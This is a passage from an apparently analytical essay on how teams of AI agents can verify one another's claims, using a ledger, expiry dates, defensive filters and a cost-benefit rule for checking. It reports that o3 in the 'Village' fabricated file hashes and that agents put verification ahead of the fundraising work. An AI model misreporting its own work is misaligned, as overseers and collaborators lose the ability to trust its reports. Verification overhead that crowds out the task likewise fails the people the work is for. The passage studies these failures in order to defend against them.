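Agents B and D repeat A's claim on 3 June, and all four agents are now talking about the hall, but the ledger entry still shows that nobody has checked. On 4 June, C opens the email and finds that A left out the word "probably". Under the group's rule, agents can draft invitations at any time but can send them only when the entry shows a checked, unexpired confirmation, so D waits until 9 June to send them.

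An expired entry becomes unverified again. If the librarian had never confirmed, the group would have had to ask again on 10 June. If the hall had then been unavailable, the ledger would have shown that the library never promised it, so the agents would have had no reason to accuse the library of breaking a deal. Because a true claim can become outdated, the later expiry date of 18 June makes the agents confirm the booking once more before the event.

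Recording doubts in separate fields also helps preserve them when an agent shortens its notes, but agents still lost many in Kwon's compression test. The ledger should therefore be kept outside the memory files that agents rewrite.

The ledger would fail if agents could fill in the "checker" field without checking. In the Village, o3 reported hashes for files that didn't exist, and it could just as easily have reported a check it never made. The program that runs the agents should therefore fill in this field from its log of which agent opened which record. It should also show an agent the relevant entry just before the agent acts, because the Village's agents often don't reread their own records.

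### The cost of doubting true reports

Every defence that rejects false claims will also reject some true ones, and most claims in an ordinary team are presumably true. Li and colleagues tested two versions of the firewall. The main version reduced unsafe responses by about 88% compared with no defence and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless examples. The simpler version reduced unsafe responses by about 95% but wrongly blocked 25% of harmless examples.

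If these rates applied to 1,000 messages between agents, 50 of them false, the results would be:

| | Main version | Simpler version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False messages stopped | 44 | 47 or 48 |
| True messages blocked | 9 or 10 | 237 or 238 |

The simpler version blocks three or four more false messages but also 228 more true ones. It would be better only if believing a false message did about 65 times as much harm as losing a true one.

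Blocking can also stop the work altogether. In tests by Xie and colleagues, the AGrail defence kept the false claim out of 79% of outputs, but only 11% of all outputs were both free of the claim and usable.

Checking takes effort away from other work even when agents reject nothing. During a Village fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, the agents worried that people wouldn't trust a campaign run by AI. Kozobarich reports that they put more effort into protocols for verifying the campaign than into reaching donors. Rules against contacting people uninvited limited what the agents could do, but the agents still treated verification as the main obstacle to donations.

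An agent can decide whether to check by comparing the cost of the check with the loss it is likely to prevent. Let $q$ be the chance that a claim is false, $L$ the number of actions wasted if the agent relies on it, and $c$ the number of actions a reliable check takes. The check is worthwhile if:

$$qL > c$$

If a claim has a 10% chance of being false and relying on it would waste 80 actions, a check that takes five actions saves a net three actions on average. If the chance is only 1%, the same check takes more actions than it saves. The loss should include the wasted work of every agent that would rely on the claim. If ten agents would each waste 80 actions, the expected loss at 1% is eight actions, so one agent should make the check and share the record it found.
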